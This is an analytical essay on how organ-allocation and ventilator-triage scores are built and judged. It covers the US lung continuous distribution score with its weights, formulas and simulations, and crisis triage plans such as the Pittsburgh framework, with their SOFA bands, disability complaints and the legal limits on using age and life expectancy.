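Leaving a factor out of a score gives it a weight of zero, so the committee's first value judgements were about which factors to include. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project* (Alcorn, 2020) describes those it rejected. The committee used waiting time only to break ties, because it favours people who are well enough to wait. The committee considered giving points to candidates whose hospitals were likely to accept an offer, which would have placed lungs faster, but feared reinforcing poor acceptance practices. It also considered favouring places where one call to a hospital could cover many candidates, but worried that this would help patients in large cities.

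To weigh the remaining factors, the OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, which turns many small comparisons into a set of weights. Each participant saw two factors at a time, chose the more important one and stated how much more important it was. Alcorn argues that patients are as capable as professionals of weighing urgency against efficiency.

Suppose a participant compares three factors. She thinks urgency is twice as important as survival after the transplant and six times as important as a short journey. She also thinks survival after the transplant is five times as important as a short journey. Each row of this table compares one factor with the others:

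| | Urgency | Later survival | Short journey | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 58% |
| Later survival | 1/2 | 1 | 5 | 1.36 | 34% |
| Short journey | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.32 | 8% |

Her answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency counts twice as much as later survival, and later survival five times as much as a short journey, then urgency should count ten times as much as a short journey, but she said six. The method finds a compromise, which for three factors only requires multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root of each product, and scaling the results to total 100%.

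Most people would find these questions easier than dividing 100 points among principles, and the overlapping answers make careless responses easier to detect. But the questions don't specify amounts. "Urgency" could mean the difference between dying tomorrow and dying next week, or between 300 and 330 days of expected life. A "short journey" could save 10 miles or 3,000. A sensible person's answer would depend on these amounts, but participants in 2020 answered before the committee had settled the scales that would fix them.

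### Who took part in 2020

The exercise closed on October 1, 2020, after 196 people had responded. According to Farr, it took about 15 minutes to complete. The OPTN had advertised it on its website, at regional meetings and in emails to professional societies and patient groups, and had asked recipients to pass it on.

Farr's slides give the number of participants in each group but don't label the groups. If the counts follow the order of the groups in the next chart, the participants included 81 people from transplant hospitals, 57 patients, 17 people from procurement organizations, 8 from laboratories that test tissue compatibility, 10 members of the general public and 13 others. The counts add up to 186, which leaves ten participants unaccounted for.

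Overall, participants gave high priority to children, survival after the transplant, survival on the waiting list, and candidates whose biology makes them hard to match. They gave less priority to past living donors and efficiency. The groups' priorities differed, and procurement staff were the exception, ranking the last two factors higher.

Miller and Alcorn mention several of the resulting percentages while explaining the final weights:

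| Factor | Exercise | Weight from March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | about 25% | 25% |
| Post-transplant survival | about 25% | 25% |
| Candidate biology | about 40% | 15% |
| Under 18 | 20% | 20% |
| Past living donor | about 12% | 5% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 10% |

The figures in the exercise column add up to about 132%, so they cannot all be averages from the same set of answers. The other five figures leave only about 8% for biology, so its 40% is the most likely to have come from somewhere else, perhaps from one group of participants. The committee cited the exercise in support of several weights, but a reader of the briefing paper cannot tell from these figures how much participants wanted to help people who are hard to match.

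### Whether an average can settle the question

The participants were not a statistically representative sample of the public. Only ten had no connection with transplantation, too few to represent a whole country. Patients supplied nearly a third of the answers, far more than in most technical decisions, but these were patients whom the OPTN, a hospital or a patient group had reached. People whom no doctor had referred for a transplant were unlikely to hear about the exercise, although the rule would affect them if they ever joined the waiting list.

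These numbers also depend on the averaging method, and neither counting each person equally nor counting each group equally is neutral. If each person counts equally, transplant hospitals have about 44% of the influence. If each group counts equally, the eight laboratory workers have as much influence as all 57 patients.

There is still a reasonable case for averaging. When people accept the same principles and disagree only about how much each should count, an average gives everyone some influence without letting anyone impose their own view. It is also better than leaving the weights to a few committee members whose values nobody has asked about.

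But an average can be a position that no one holds. If half the participants would give urgency 50 points and later survival none, and the other half would do the reverse, the average gives each factor 25, and both halves may think the result is wrong. Miller and Alcorn report that most participants rated the two as equally important, so the equal weights in the final score do not seem to come from averaging opposing views.

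Averaging also discards people's reasons. Procurement staff may have favoured efficiency because they know how often long journeys go wrong, or because long journeys make their own work harder. The first reason should matter to patients too, while the second should count for little when lives are at stake, yet both affect the average in the same way. Participants could explain their answers in written comments, which gave the committee some chance to tell such reasons apart. Popularity also doesn't make a criterion fair, since a similar exercise in Seattle in the 1960s might well have given some weight to churchgoing.

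Alcorn said in advance that the majority view would not bind the committee, because any proposal had to comply with the law. It was right to treat the exercise as evidence about what people value rather than as a vote, and doing so left the committee responsible for the weights. The full proposal drew 237 responses when it went out for comment in 2021, and fewer than 1% of respondents opposed it. These comments are better evidence of acceptance than the exercise, since people could see the actual rule and its predicted effects, although Miller and Alcorn warn against reading such comments as an opinion poll.

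### Testing the weights

The committee then asked the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients to simulate the results of different weights. The first round tested four versions, with weights on placement efficiency ranging from 6% to 40%. The second round, which Valapour and colleagues describe, used candidates from 2018 and 2019 and ran each version ten times. Every version gave 15% to biology, 20% to children and 5% to past living donors. They differed in the weight on efficiency and in whether urgency counted as much as post-transplant survival or twice as much.

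| Urgency against later survival | Efficiency weight | Deaths on the list | Died within two years of transplant | Median distance (nautical miles) | Lungs expected to fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | – | 435 | 23.4% | 195 | 81% |
| Equal | 10% | 260 | 23.4% | 353 | 79% |
| Equal | 15% | 269 | 23.6% | 283 | 73% |
| Equal | 20% | 280 | 24.1% | 236 | 69% |
| Two to one | 10% | 231 | 23.7% | 345 | 78% |
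| Two to one | 15% | 236 | 24.1% | 288 | 74% |
| Two to one | 20% | 247 | 23.9% | 245 | 71% |

Every simulated version of the score cut deaths on the waiting list by at least 36%, and the best and worst differed by only 49 deaths. Removing the zones therefore seems to have mattered far more than the exact weights. Under the old rule, lungs often travelled farthest for the least urgent candidates. In the simulations this largely reversed, with more lungs staying within 50 miles and those flown long distances going to urgent candidates.

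Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the same simulation model to draw trade-off curves, which show how much of one goal the OPTN would give up to gain more of another. Lowering the weight on efficiency reduced deaths and increased travel distances. As the weight got lower, further cuts prevented fewer deaths and added more travel. In the table, lowering the efficiency weight from 20% to 10% with equal survival weights prevents 20 deaths over two years and raises the median distance by half.

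The committee chose 10%, the figure from the exercise. Anyone who thinks 20 lives are worth longer journeys will agree, provided that the simulation included all the costs of travel. Some commenters doubted this and warned of logistical problems that the score did not capture. (An emergency change in 2026 raised the weight to 15%.)

The choice of equal weights for urgency and later survival doesn't follow clearly from the published totals. Miller and Alcorn say this version produced the best combined survival before and after transplant. But at 10% efficiency, the two-to-one version had 29 fewer deaths on the list. Its death rate after transplant was 0.27 percentage points higher, or about 14 more deaths among roughly 5,100 recipients, so on these averages it saves slightly more people. The committee's decision is still defensible, because differences this small could be chance and two years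 of follow-up may miss later gains from choosing recipients who live longer.

Some commenters wanted less weight on survival after the transplant because it is hard to predict. The committee had extended the forecast from one year to five, since about 90% of recipients survive the first year and a one-year forecast barely separates them. The C-statistic was 0.593 for the five-year model and 0.606 for the one-year model, so neither was much better than guessing. The committee replied that the longer forecast was almost as reliable as the shorter one, which is true but does not address the objection that both were too weak to count for a quarter of the score. A better reply is that a weak but well-calibrated model gives most candidates similar forecasts, so it changes their ranking less than its 25 points suggest. The longer horizon also disadvantaged older people. In the simulations, the share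 of transplants going to those aged 65 or over fell from 36% to between 30% and 33%, though deaths on the list fell in every age group.

The trade-off curves also informed the weight for children, whose transplant rates hardly improved once that weight passed 20%. For blood type, most of the benefit came at a weight of around 5%, and a weight above 10% risked leaving types A and AB worse off than types O and B.

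The committee's main reason for cutting the weight for past living donors from 12% to 5% is less convincing. Miller and Alcorn say that a higher weight would have meant less weight for something else, and that past donors very rarely need a lung. But a ranking depends only on the proportions between the weights, so giving past donors 12% and shrinking all the other weights proportionally would leave the order of all other candidates unchanged. Because past donors so rarely need a lung, giving them more priority would disadvantage other candidates very little.

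### The rating scales

A factor's weight is the most points it can contribute, and its rating scale determines what share of those points each candidate receives. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) contains the formulas in use before the 2026 change. In this table, W is the number of days a candidate is expected to live in the next 365 without a transplant, and P is the number expected in the first 1,826 days (five years) after one. The letters c and h are the proportions of donors that a candidate's antibodies and height, respectively, rule out.

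| Factor | Weight | Rating, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | 25 | (25^(1 − W/365) − 1) ÷ 24 |
| Post-transplant survival | 25 | P ÷ 1,826 |
| Blood type | 5 | O 1, B 0.448, A 0.061, AB 0 |
| cPRA | 5 | (100^c − 1) ÷ 99 |
| Height | 5 | (100^h − 1) ÷ 99 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 1 or 0 |
| Past living donor | 5 | 1 or 0 |
| Travel efficiency | 5 | a line that falls with distance |
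| Proximity efficiency | 5 | a curve that falls with distance |

The committee regarded survival after the transplant as a measure of total good, to which every extra day contributes equally, so its scale is a straight line. It treated urgency as a matter of equity, meaning a fair chance of an offer before it is too late. Miller and Alcorn explain that somebody with four days left loses a quarter of their remaining chances when a day passes, while somebody with 100 days left loses 1%. The scale for urgency is therefore exponential, and each lost day adds more points than the one before.

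The scales for antibodies and height are exponential for a similar reason. A candidate who can accept 2 in 100 donors has twice as many chances as a candidate who can accept 1, whereas being able to accept 98 rather than 97 hardly matters.

The formulas follow this reasoning only loosely. By the committee's example, a day should count 25 times as much for a person with four days left as for a person with 100, but on the actual curve it counts about 2.3 times as much. For antibodies, a candidate gets 4.56 points at a cPRA of 98%, 4.77 at 99% and 5 at 100%. The step from 98% to 99% halves the number of compatible donors but adds only a fifth of a point. In the kidney rule, the same step roughly doubles the points, which fits the reasoning much better.

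Miller and Alcorn suggest that using one curve for blood type, antibodies and height turns an ethical question into one of "objective and measurable medical criteria". Data can show what proportion of donors each candidate must refuse, and it is fair to treat equal obstacles equally. But the shape of the curve remains a value judgement, because data cannot determine how many points an obstacle deserves.

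Each distance scale takes the straight-line distance in nautical miles between the two hospitals (d):

Travel rating = 1 − [6.3d + 247.63(d − 43.44)⁺ − 104.44(d − 67.17)⁺ − 128.34(d − 86.9)⁺] ÷ 116,989.1

Proximity rating = 1 up to 45 miles; 1 − 0.15(d − 45) ÷ 45 between 45 and 90 miles; 0.875 ÷ (1 + e^(0.0025(d − 1,500))) from 90 miles

The raised plus sign means that a bracket counts only when it is positive. The travel line represents cost and drops most steeply between about 43 and 87 miles, where surgical teams switch from driving to flying. Once a team is flying, each extra mile adds little cost. The proximity curve represents other difficulties of distance, such as surgeons' time and the risk of delays. It also falls most steeply where teams switch to flying, between 45 and 90 miles, and has a second, much gentler drop centred on 1,500 miles.

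### Two candidates under the 2023 rule

Suppose two adults are on the same match run. Neither has antibodies or has ever donated an organ.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days alive in the next year without a transplant | 200 | 330 |
| Expected days alive in the five years after one | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Blood type | O | A |
| Donors ruled out by height | half | none |
| Distance from the donor | 800 miles | 100 miles |

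A scores 32.99 and B scores 28.69, so A receives the first offer. The next table breaks down A's lead by factor, multiplying each factor's weight by A's rating minus B's.

| Factor | A's rating | B's rating | Difference | Weight | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | 0.137 | 0.015 | 0.122 | 25 | 3.05 |
| Post-transplant survival | 0.657 | 0.767 | −0.110 | 25 | −2.74 |
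| Blood type | 1.000 | 0.061 | 0.939 | 5 | 4.70 |
| Height | 0.091 | 0 | 0.091 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Travel efficiency | 0.792 | 0.919 | −0.127 | 5 | −0.63 |
| Proximity efficiency | 0.745 | 0.849 | −0.104 | 5 | −0.52 |
| Total | | | | | 4.31 |

Blood type has a fifth of the weight of urgency but contributes more to the result, because candidates A and B are at nearly opposite ends of the blood type scale. Their urgency scores are close, although A is expected to die much sooner. A leads on urgency by 3.05 points, but would lead by 8.9 if the scale were a straight line. The actual scale is exponential and gives most of its points to people very close to death, so urgency has less influence among moderately ill candidates than its weight of 25 suggests.

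The example uses the blood type ratings as corrected in September 2023. The original table gave type O only 0.4550 points and type A 0.0455. With those figures, candidates A and B would have almost tied, at 28.45 and 28.43, even though the weight on blood type was 5 before and after the correction.

Distance has little effect. A is 700 miles farther away but loses only 1.15 points for it, and would stay ahead of B at any distance up to about 2,200 miles. Under the 250-mile circle rule, B would have come first regardless of their scores.

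The 25 points for patient access make no difference here, since neither candidate gets any of them. Adults who have never donated an organ can score at most 75 points, of which urgency and survival after transplant each account for a third, biology for a fifth and efficiency for about 13%.

The 20 points for being under 18 can offset a large difference in medical urgency. If a 17-year-old is expected to live 330 days without a transplant, an otherwise identical adult would match that score only with about 22 days to live. The score replaced hard boundaries but still has one at age 18, because the points depend on age at registration. Somebody who joins the list the day before turning 18 gets all 20 points, while somebody who joins the day after gets none. The committee considered a sliding scale but rejected it for the time being because it had no clinical evidence linking each year of age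 to a number of points.

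## Writing triage rules for ventilators and intensive care beds

Organ allocation rules are in use every day, and national records show their effects. States and hospitals write crisis standards of care, by contrast, for emergencies that may never come. In a shortage, each hospital has to rank its own patients within hours, with no national list or central computer. It may also take a ventilator away from a patient who is already using it, which doesn't happen with transplanted organs.

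Ventilator rules also tend to reverse the order of the US liver list. High bilirubin and creatinine raise a liver candidate's priority because they indicate a high risk of death without a transplant, but in most ventilator plans they lower a patient's priority. Nearly everyone who needs a ventilator will die soon without one, so urgency doesn't distinguish between patients, and the plans rank them by their chance of surviving with one.

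### The SOFA score

Most US plans measure the chance of survival with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). It gives each of six organ systems between 0 and 4 points, for a total of 0 to 24. Lambden, Laterre and colleagues (2019), in *The SOFA score*, set out the full scale, of which these are the two ends:

| System | Measurement | 0 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen pressure in the blood divided by the oxygen share of the air breathed in | Above 400 | Below 100, with breathing support |
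| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades consciousness | 15 | Below 6 |
| Circulation | Average blood pressure, and drugs to raise it | Above 70 mmHg | High doses of drugs such as norepinephrine |
| Liver | Bilirubin (mg/dL) | Below 1.2 | Above 12 |
| Clotting | Platelets (thousands per microlitre) | Above 150 | Below 20 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine (mg/dL) or urine output | Below 1.2 | Above 5.0, or under 200 mL of urine a day |

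Clinicians use the worst value from each 24-hour period. All six systems count equally, so a score of 8 can mean that two organs have failed completely or that several are mildly impaired.

The doctors who agreed on SOFA after a meeting in 1994 designed it to describe how organ failure develops in intensive care, not to predict who would die, although later studies found that higher scores went with higher mortality. Some of its features are awkward in a rationing rule. A person on long-term dialysis may have a creatinine above 5 on an ordinary day, and so start with four points for a condition that poses no new danger. Clinicians cannot properly score a sedated patient on the coma scale, so they often use the last value from before the patient went on the ventilator, or assume a normal one.

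Researchers also revised the score in 2025, after states had written their plans. According to *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, the new version, SOFA-2, keeps the same six systems but has new thresholds, which shifted the distribution of scores. A state that switched to SOFA-2 without adjusting its cut-offs would therefore change which patients fall on each side of them.

### The Pittsburgh framework

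The best-known US protocol comes from the University of Pittsburgh. White and Lo published it in *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* on March 26, 2020, as the first wave of COVID-19 was filling hospitals. Suresh reported in *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?* that hundreds of hospitals had adopted the policy or were adopting it. North Carolina's hospitals adapted it for their own protocol.

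Under the framework, a triage officer decides whether a patient gets a ventilator, instead of the doctors treating that patient. The officer is a doctor experienced in critical care and is helped by a nurse and an administrator. This arrangement spares the treating doctors a conflict of loyalties and should make decisions more consistent. The team tries to finish its first assessment within 90 minutes. It scores everyone who needs intensive care, including people whose illness is unrelated to the pandemic, and gives priority to patients with the lowest scores. At least twice a day, hospital leaders and triage officers decide which scores qualify for treatment, based on how many beds and ventilators are left.

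The points have changed considerably between versions. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency*, dated April 9, 2021, is the later version in this table.

| | March 2020 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival to hospital discharge | 1 to 4 points for a SOFA score of under 6, 6–8, 9–11, or 12 and over | 1 to 4 points for a predicted risk of death of under 25%, 25–49%, 50–75%, or over 75% |
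| Survival afterwards | 2 points for a major illness that shortens life; 4 if death is likely within a year | 4 points if death is likely within a year |
| Essential workers | Priority, through points or a tie-break | 1 point off |
| Very disadvantaged neighbourhood | No adjustment | 1 point off |
| First tie-break | Younger age band | Younger patient, if the age gap is significant |
| Final tie-break | Lottery | Lottery |

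To estimate the risk of death in hospital, the 2021 version suggests LAPS2, a severity score that appeared more accurate than SOFA and better calibrated for Black patients. That version still describes a scale of 1 to 8, but the two deductions can lower a patient's total to −1.

Suppose three patients will each die without a ventilator, and only two ventilators are free. G is a 58-year-old bus driver with chronic lung disease who would probably live another four years after recovering. H is 66, retired and previously healthy. J is 40, previously healthy, works from home and would probably live another 40 years. None of them lives in a very disadvantaged neighbourhood.

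| | G | H | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA score | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Risk of dying in hospital, even with a ventilator | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| March 2020: points for survival to discharge | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| March 2020: points for other illness | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **March 2020: total** | **5** | **2** | **3** |
| April 2021: points for survival to discharge | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| April 2021: points for death within a year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
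| April 2021: essential worker | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **April 2021: total** | **2** | **2** | **3** |

The first version gives the ventilators to H and J, and the second gives them to G and H. G needed two changes to overtake J. Ignoring the lung disease brings G level with J at three points, but J would win the tie-break because J is younger. Subtracting a point because G drives a bus then puts G ahead.

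Hospitals can also sort patients into three colour-coded groups, with everyone who scores 1 to 3 in the top group. White and Lo call both methods reasonable, since the full scale uses more information and the groups avoid making a life depend on a one-point difference. The choice can still determine who lives. Under the 2020 version, H would get the last ventilator on the full scale because H has the best chance of survival. With colour groups, H and J would tie, and J would get it because of age.

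### Taking a ventilator away

Under the framework, patients get a ventilator for a trial period. The hospital sets the length of the trial based on what doctors know about the disease. The triage team reassesses patients at intervals, and those who improve keep the ventilator. If other patients are waiting, the team withdraws the ventilator from anyone who has become substantially worse, and can end a trial early after a catastrophe such as a massive stroke. Neither version gives a clear instruction for patients who don't improve but don't get much worse.

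The appeals process is more rigorous for withdrawal than for the first decision. A patient who is denied a ventilator at the outset can appeal only by claiming that the team made a mistake in the score or the tie-break. An appeal against withdrawal goes to a separate committee of at least three people, which decides by majority vote. Nobody can win an appeal by objecting to the framework itself.

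The University of California's plan, *Allocation of Scarce Critical Resources under Crisis Standards of Care* (Black, Buhr and colleagues, 2020), goes further. It would let a hospital move a ventilator to a new patient who is more likely to survive, subject to the law and to automatic review by a committee. If a fourth patient with an excellent chance of survival arrived the day after G or J started treatment, the plan could allow a transfer even if G or J had not deteriorated.

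Black and colleagues argue that treating people as equals requires hospitals to consider such transfers. Otherwise, who lives depends on who fell ill first, which amounts to first-come, first-served. This argument is sound but incomplete. Allowing frequent transfers could save fewer people, because patients who need two weeks on a ventilator gain nothing from three days. Colorado's 2020 plan allowed withdrawal only after 14 to 21 days. Withdrawing treatment also distresses families and staff in a way that not starting it may not, and its legality was uncertain in many states.

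People who use their own ventilators at home had a particular reason to worry, because a hospital that pooled every machine in the building could have given theirs to another patient. The 2021 Pittsburgh version and the California plan both forbid reallocating a patient's personal ventilator.

### Exclusion lists and the frailty scale

Under the Pittsburgh framework, everyone who would normally qualify for intensive care remains eligible. White and Lo argue that exclusions make people feel that their lives are "not worth saving" and are unnecessary when a ranking can serve the same purpose. Exclusions are also too rigid for a shortage that may ease within days.

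*Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* describes the first step of New York's 2015 guidelines, which excludes adults whose conditions cause immediate or near-immediate death even with aggressive treatment. The next step ranks the remaining patients by SOFA score, and hospitals reassess them after 48 and 120 hours. Scores of 7 or below form the top tier and scores of 8 to 11 the second, with a lottery to settle ties. H would therefore get one ventilator, and G and J would have equal chances of getting the other. New York's exclusions are narrow and nearly match the patients whom doctors would never put on a ventilator, but other states excluded people who could have lived for years.

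England used a different measure, the Clinical Frailty Scale. On March 20, 2020, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service, told hospitals to assess all adults on the scale at admission. The scale has nine levels, from very fit to terminally ill, and depends largely on how much help a person needs in daily life. Doctors were to consider whether critical care was appropriate for anyone at level 5 or above. People at level 5 need help with things like heavy housework, transport and managing money.

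Many people with learning disabilities, autism or cerebral palsy need that kind of help all their lives, although they may be no more likely than others to die in intensive care. After disability groups protested and families threatened legal action, NICE changed the guidance on March 25. It told hospitals to assess younger people and people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism individually instead of using the scale. Frailty is a reasonable predictor for older people, in whom a growing need for help often reflects failing health, but NICE had wrongly applied the scale to people whose need for help had other causes.

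### What state plans had in common

For *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020) searched for every state's published ventilator guidelines in the spring of 2020 and found them for 26 states. Fifteen used the SOFA score and three used a modified version. Eleven excluded some patients before scoring them, while three recommended against doing so. As a first tie-break, six used age and five considered first-come, first-served. Twenty-two discussed withdrawing ventilators, but few explained how to tell families or support the staff involved. None reported testing whether its rule worked or described how the state would check that hospitals followed it.

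The plans agreed more about principles than about rules. *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic*, another review of state documents, found that the five most complete plans all relied on principles such as justice, fairness, proportionality and the duty to care. These principles do not determine how many points to assign for a failing kidney, as the SOFA bands in four protocols show. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* gives the bands for the three states.

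| SOFA score | Pittsburgh, March 2020 | Colorado, 2020 | Maryland, 2021 | New York, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point | Top tier |
| 8 | 2 points | 2 points | 1 point | Middle tier |
| 10 | 3 points | 3 points | 2 points | Middle tier |
| 12 | 4 points | 3 points | 3 points | Bottom tier |

The differences between states widened when patients had other illnesses. Piscitello and colleagues describe a patient with a SOFA score of 6 who would probably die of another condition within a year. New York's rules would have given that patient high priority, while those of neighbouring Pennsylvania would have given only intermediate priority. It is hard to think of a reason why crossing a state line should change a patient's claim to treatment, though some variation is harmless because hospitals in different states rarely compete for the same ventilator.

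### The disability complaints

In March 2020, disability groups began filing complaints with the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The Center for Public Representation's *Resolution of Federal Complaint Filed by CPR and Partners Sets National Precedent* (2020) reports nearly a dozen complaints from one coalition. On March 28, the office reminded hospitals that civil rights laws still applied in an emergency. Hospitals could not deny care because of stereotypes, quality of life or a person's supposed worth, and had to assess each patient individually.

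The first settlement, with Alabama, concerned an easy case. According to the Center for Public Representation, Alabama told hospitals in a 2010 document to withhold ventilators from people with certain intellectual or cognitive impairments. HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) explains that the state had issued new guidelines in February but left the old ones on some of its websites, so it was unclear which applied. On April 8 Alabama agreed to renounce the 2010 criteria and not to use similar exclusions or age cut-offs. Eight days later HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020) announced a second settlement. According to JD Supra's *HHS OCR Announces Resolution of First COVID-19 Civil-Rights Investigations*, Pennsylvania had stopped automatically giving lower priority to people with particular disabilities.

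The Pittsburgh framework changed in the same weeks. White and Lo had listed examples of illnesses that added two points to a patient's score and so lowered their priority, such as moderate dementia and moderately severe lung disease, and of illnesses that added four. The list also used age, since kidney failure added two points for patients under 75 and four for older patients. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (2020), dated April 3, dropped the list on the advice of disability specialists, who feared that triage teams would apply it without assessing each patient individually. Patients now received two points if a doctor expected them to live less than five years, and four if less than one.

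Before the June 26 settlement, Tennessee had planned to disqualify people with conditions such as advanced neuromuscular disease, metastatic cancer and traumatic brain injury. HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) reports that the state removed those exclusions and also stopped counting long-term life expectancy, considering only the risk of imminent death. Hospitals could no longer give patients lower priority because their age or disability meant they would need a ventilator longer. They also had to adjust the survival score where a disability would distort it, which would cover the dialysis patient with permanently high creatinine.

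Utah settled in August 2020. In January 2021 the office announced similar changes by North Carolina, two regional bodies in Texas and the Indian Health Service, and in May it announced Arizona's. Some plans changed without a settlement. The State of Colorado's *Crisis Standards of Care Triage Standards* (2020) dropped categorical exclusions in April 2020 and called this a "fundamental change". In little more than a year, the office had moved from opposing exclusions by diagnosis to opposing any use of long-term life expectancy. It closed the Alabama and Tennessee cases without a finding of liability, so those settlements did not establish that the law requires the broader position.

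### Whether life expectancy should count

In the example, G and J each have a 40% chance of surviving with a ventilator. Treating J would save 16 years of life on average, and treating G would save 1.6. A rule that counts only the patients who leave hospital alive ignores this difference and so gives up many years of life. White and Lo originally rejected such a rule, calling it "a thin conception" of the greatest good for the greatest number.

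The 2021 version explicitly treats a patient expected to live three more years the same as one expected to live 30. The University of Pittsburgh argues that counting long-term survival would be unfair because it would penalise people for disabilities that shorten life and for diseases that poverty makes worse. Someone whose illness had already made life harder would then also lose a ventilator because of it. Advocates in Tennessee wanted a "disability-neutral" rule for similar reasons, according to Breaking Ground's *Tennessee has a New Crisis Care Policy, Thanks to COVID-19*.

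A triage team with 90 minutes and an unfamiliar patient also cannot forecast five-year survival well, and may overestimate how much a visible disability shortens life. This practical objection to the two-point category is strong, but it is weaker when the difference is as large and clear as between G and J. In such cases the rule depends on the fairness argument, and people who accept that argument should be willing to say that G's claim is as strong as J's.

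The 2021 version does not apply the argument consistently, because it still adds four points when doctors expect death within a year. A patient with a 20% risk of dying in hospital and 11 months to live scores five, and ranks below a patient with an 80% risk and no other illness, who scores four. This ranking makes sense only if years of life matter. The rule also creates a sharp boundary, since a forecast of 13 months would have added nothing to the first patient's score.

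A one-year horizon may be longer than federal officials wanted. In its guidance, the HHS Office for Civil Rights recommends considering the likelihood of death before discharge or "imminently after" it, which probably excludes a death 11 months later. Maryland's 2021 protocol also kept a one-year criterion, worth three points.

### Age as a tie-break

Every version of the Pittsburgh framework favours younger patients in a tie, on the grounds that they have had the least opportunity to live through life's stages. Persad and colleagues defend a modified form of this youngest-first principle. The 2021 version adds that this priority would partly offset racial disparities, because COVID-19 was killing members of minority groups at younger ages. It would also help people with conditions such as cystic fibrosis, who tend to face life-threatening illness earlier than others.

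Federal age discrimination rules make this hard to put in a plan, as they did for the kidney committee in 2011. The Office for Civil Rights says that naming age as a reason for lower priority is generally unlawful, even as one factor among many. An exception covers cases where age stands in for something that a programme must measure and cannot practically measure another way, but each hospital would have to prove that the exception applies. In limited circumstances, a doctor may consider age as clinical evidence about one patient's chance of survival.

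The exception does not fit the fairness argument well. The Pittsburgh tie-break uses age to measure how much life somebody has already had. Age measures that perfectly, but it is hard to show that a hospital needs to measure it. A hospital that wanted to avoid the legal risk could go straight to the lottery, which would give G and J equal chances if they tied.

### Disadvantage and essential work

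Ranking patients by their chance of survival tends to disadvantage poorer people. They arrive with more heart and kidney disease, often because of worse housing, jobs and medical care, and so receive worse scores. The 2021 version is meant to correct for this with the Area Deprivation Index, which combines 17 measures of poverty, education, employment and housing for neighbourhoods of about 1,500 people. It subtracts one point from the score of anyone who lives in the three most disadvantaged of the index's ten levels. A clerk can look up an address in under a minute. Using a patient's race directly would face major legal and political barriers.

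An address is a rough guide to a person's circumstances, so the adjustment misses poor patients in prosperous areas and helps prosperous patients in poor ones. It also subtracts the same point whether or not poverty made the patient's score worse. Without any correction, though, patients would bear the effects of existing inequality, and a hospital in a crisis could not investigate each person's life.

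The framework's reason for favouring essential workers changed between versions. In 2020 White and Lo gave priority to people who were "central to the public health response", including cleaners as well as doctors. This argument rests on instrumental value, and Piscitello and colleagues report the objection that somebody sick enough to need a ventilator is unlikely to be back at work before the emergency ends. The 2021 version relies on reciprocity, and gives a point to workers who took on a higher risk of infection for everyone else's benefit. This answers the objection and explains why the group now includes bus drivers, farm workers and grocery clerks. But as the group grows, priority helps each member less and further disadvantages those outside it, such as carers who took similar risks at home without pay.

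A one-point adjustment for essential workers is large, because each band for the risk of death covers about 25 percentage points. A worker with a 74% risk of dying can tie with another patient whose risk is 26%, and if the worker is much younger, the worker gets the ventilator. The size of the adjustment is public, so people can object to it, but the framework includes no calculation to justify it.

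### Use in practice and the law since 2024

States seldom activated these rules. Arizona did in the summer of 2020, Idaho in September 2021 and Alaska soon afterwards. Staff and beds were often scarcer than ventilators. Hospitals mostly responded by postponing operations, giving each nurse more patients and treating people in converted rooms, which lowered the standard of care for many patients at once. Doctors at Alaska's largest hospital described having to choose among several patients for one intensive care bed. There is little public evidence that any US hospital used a triage score to refuse someone a ventilator or take one away, so it is unclear how teams would have applied the scores under pressure.

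The law has become firmer since then. A federal rule on disability discrimination took effect on July 8, 2024, and according to the HHS fact sheet, the rule's section on medical treatment applies during crisis standards of care. Hospitals that receive federal money may not deny treatment because of bias or because they think a disabled person's life is worth less. They may still refuse treatment that would not work for a particular patient. HHS proposed a change to the rule in December 2025 and made another in May 2026, but these concern gender dysphoria and website accessibility.

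State plans have drawn less federal attention since the pandemic. The most recent agreement on HHS's list, last reviewed in June 2025, is Arizona's from May 2021. The 2024 rule leaves room for disagreement about life expectancy. It bans measures that discount the value of extending life because of disability, so a triage rule clearly cannot count a year of a disabled person's life as less than a full year. A triage rule that counted every year equally would avoid that discount but still rank G below J, because G has fewer years left.

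## Checking whether a triage score predicts survival equally well for everyone

A triage plan based on SOFA assumes that patients with the same score have about the same chance of surviving, whoever they are. Researchers have tested this assumption on the records of intensive care patients. Those patients all received treatment, so researchers can count the survivors whom a triage rule would have turned away.

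### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a score separates patients who die from patients who survive. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a worse score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Ties count as half, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC here is the same as the C-statistic reported for MELD.

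Calibration is agreement between the risk a score predicts and the outcomes that follow. To check it by group, an auditor takes patients with the same score and compares how many died in each group. A score can do equally well on discrimination in two groups and still fail on calibration, as in this invented example:

| Score | Group X: patients | Group X: deaths | Group Y: patients | Group Y: deaths |
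|---|---|---|---|---|
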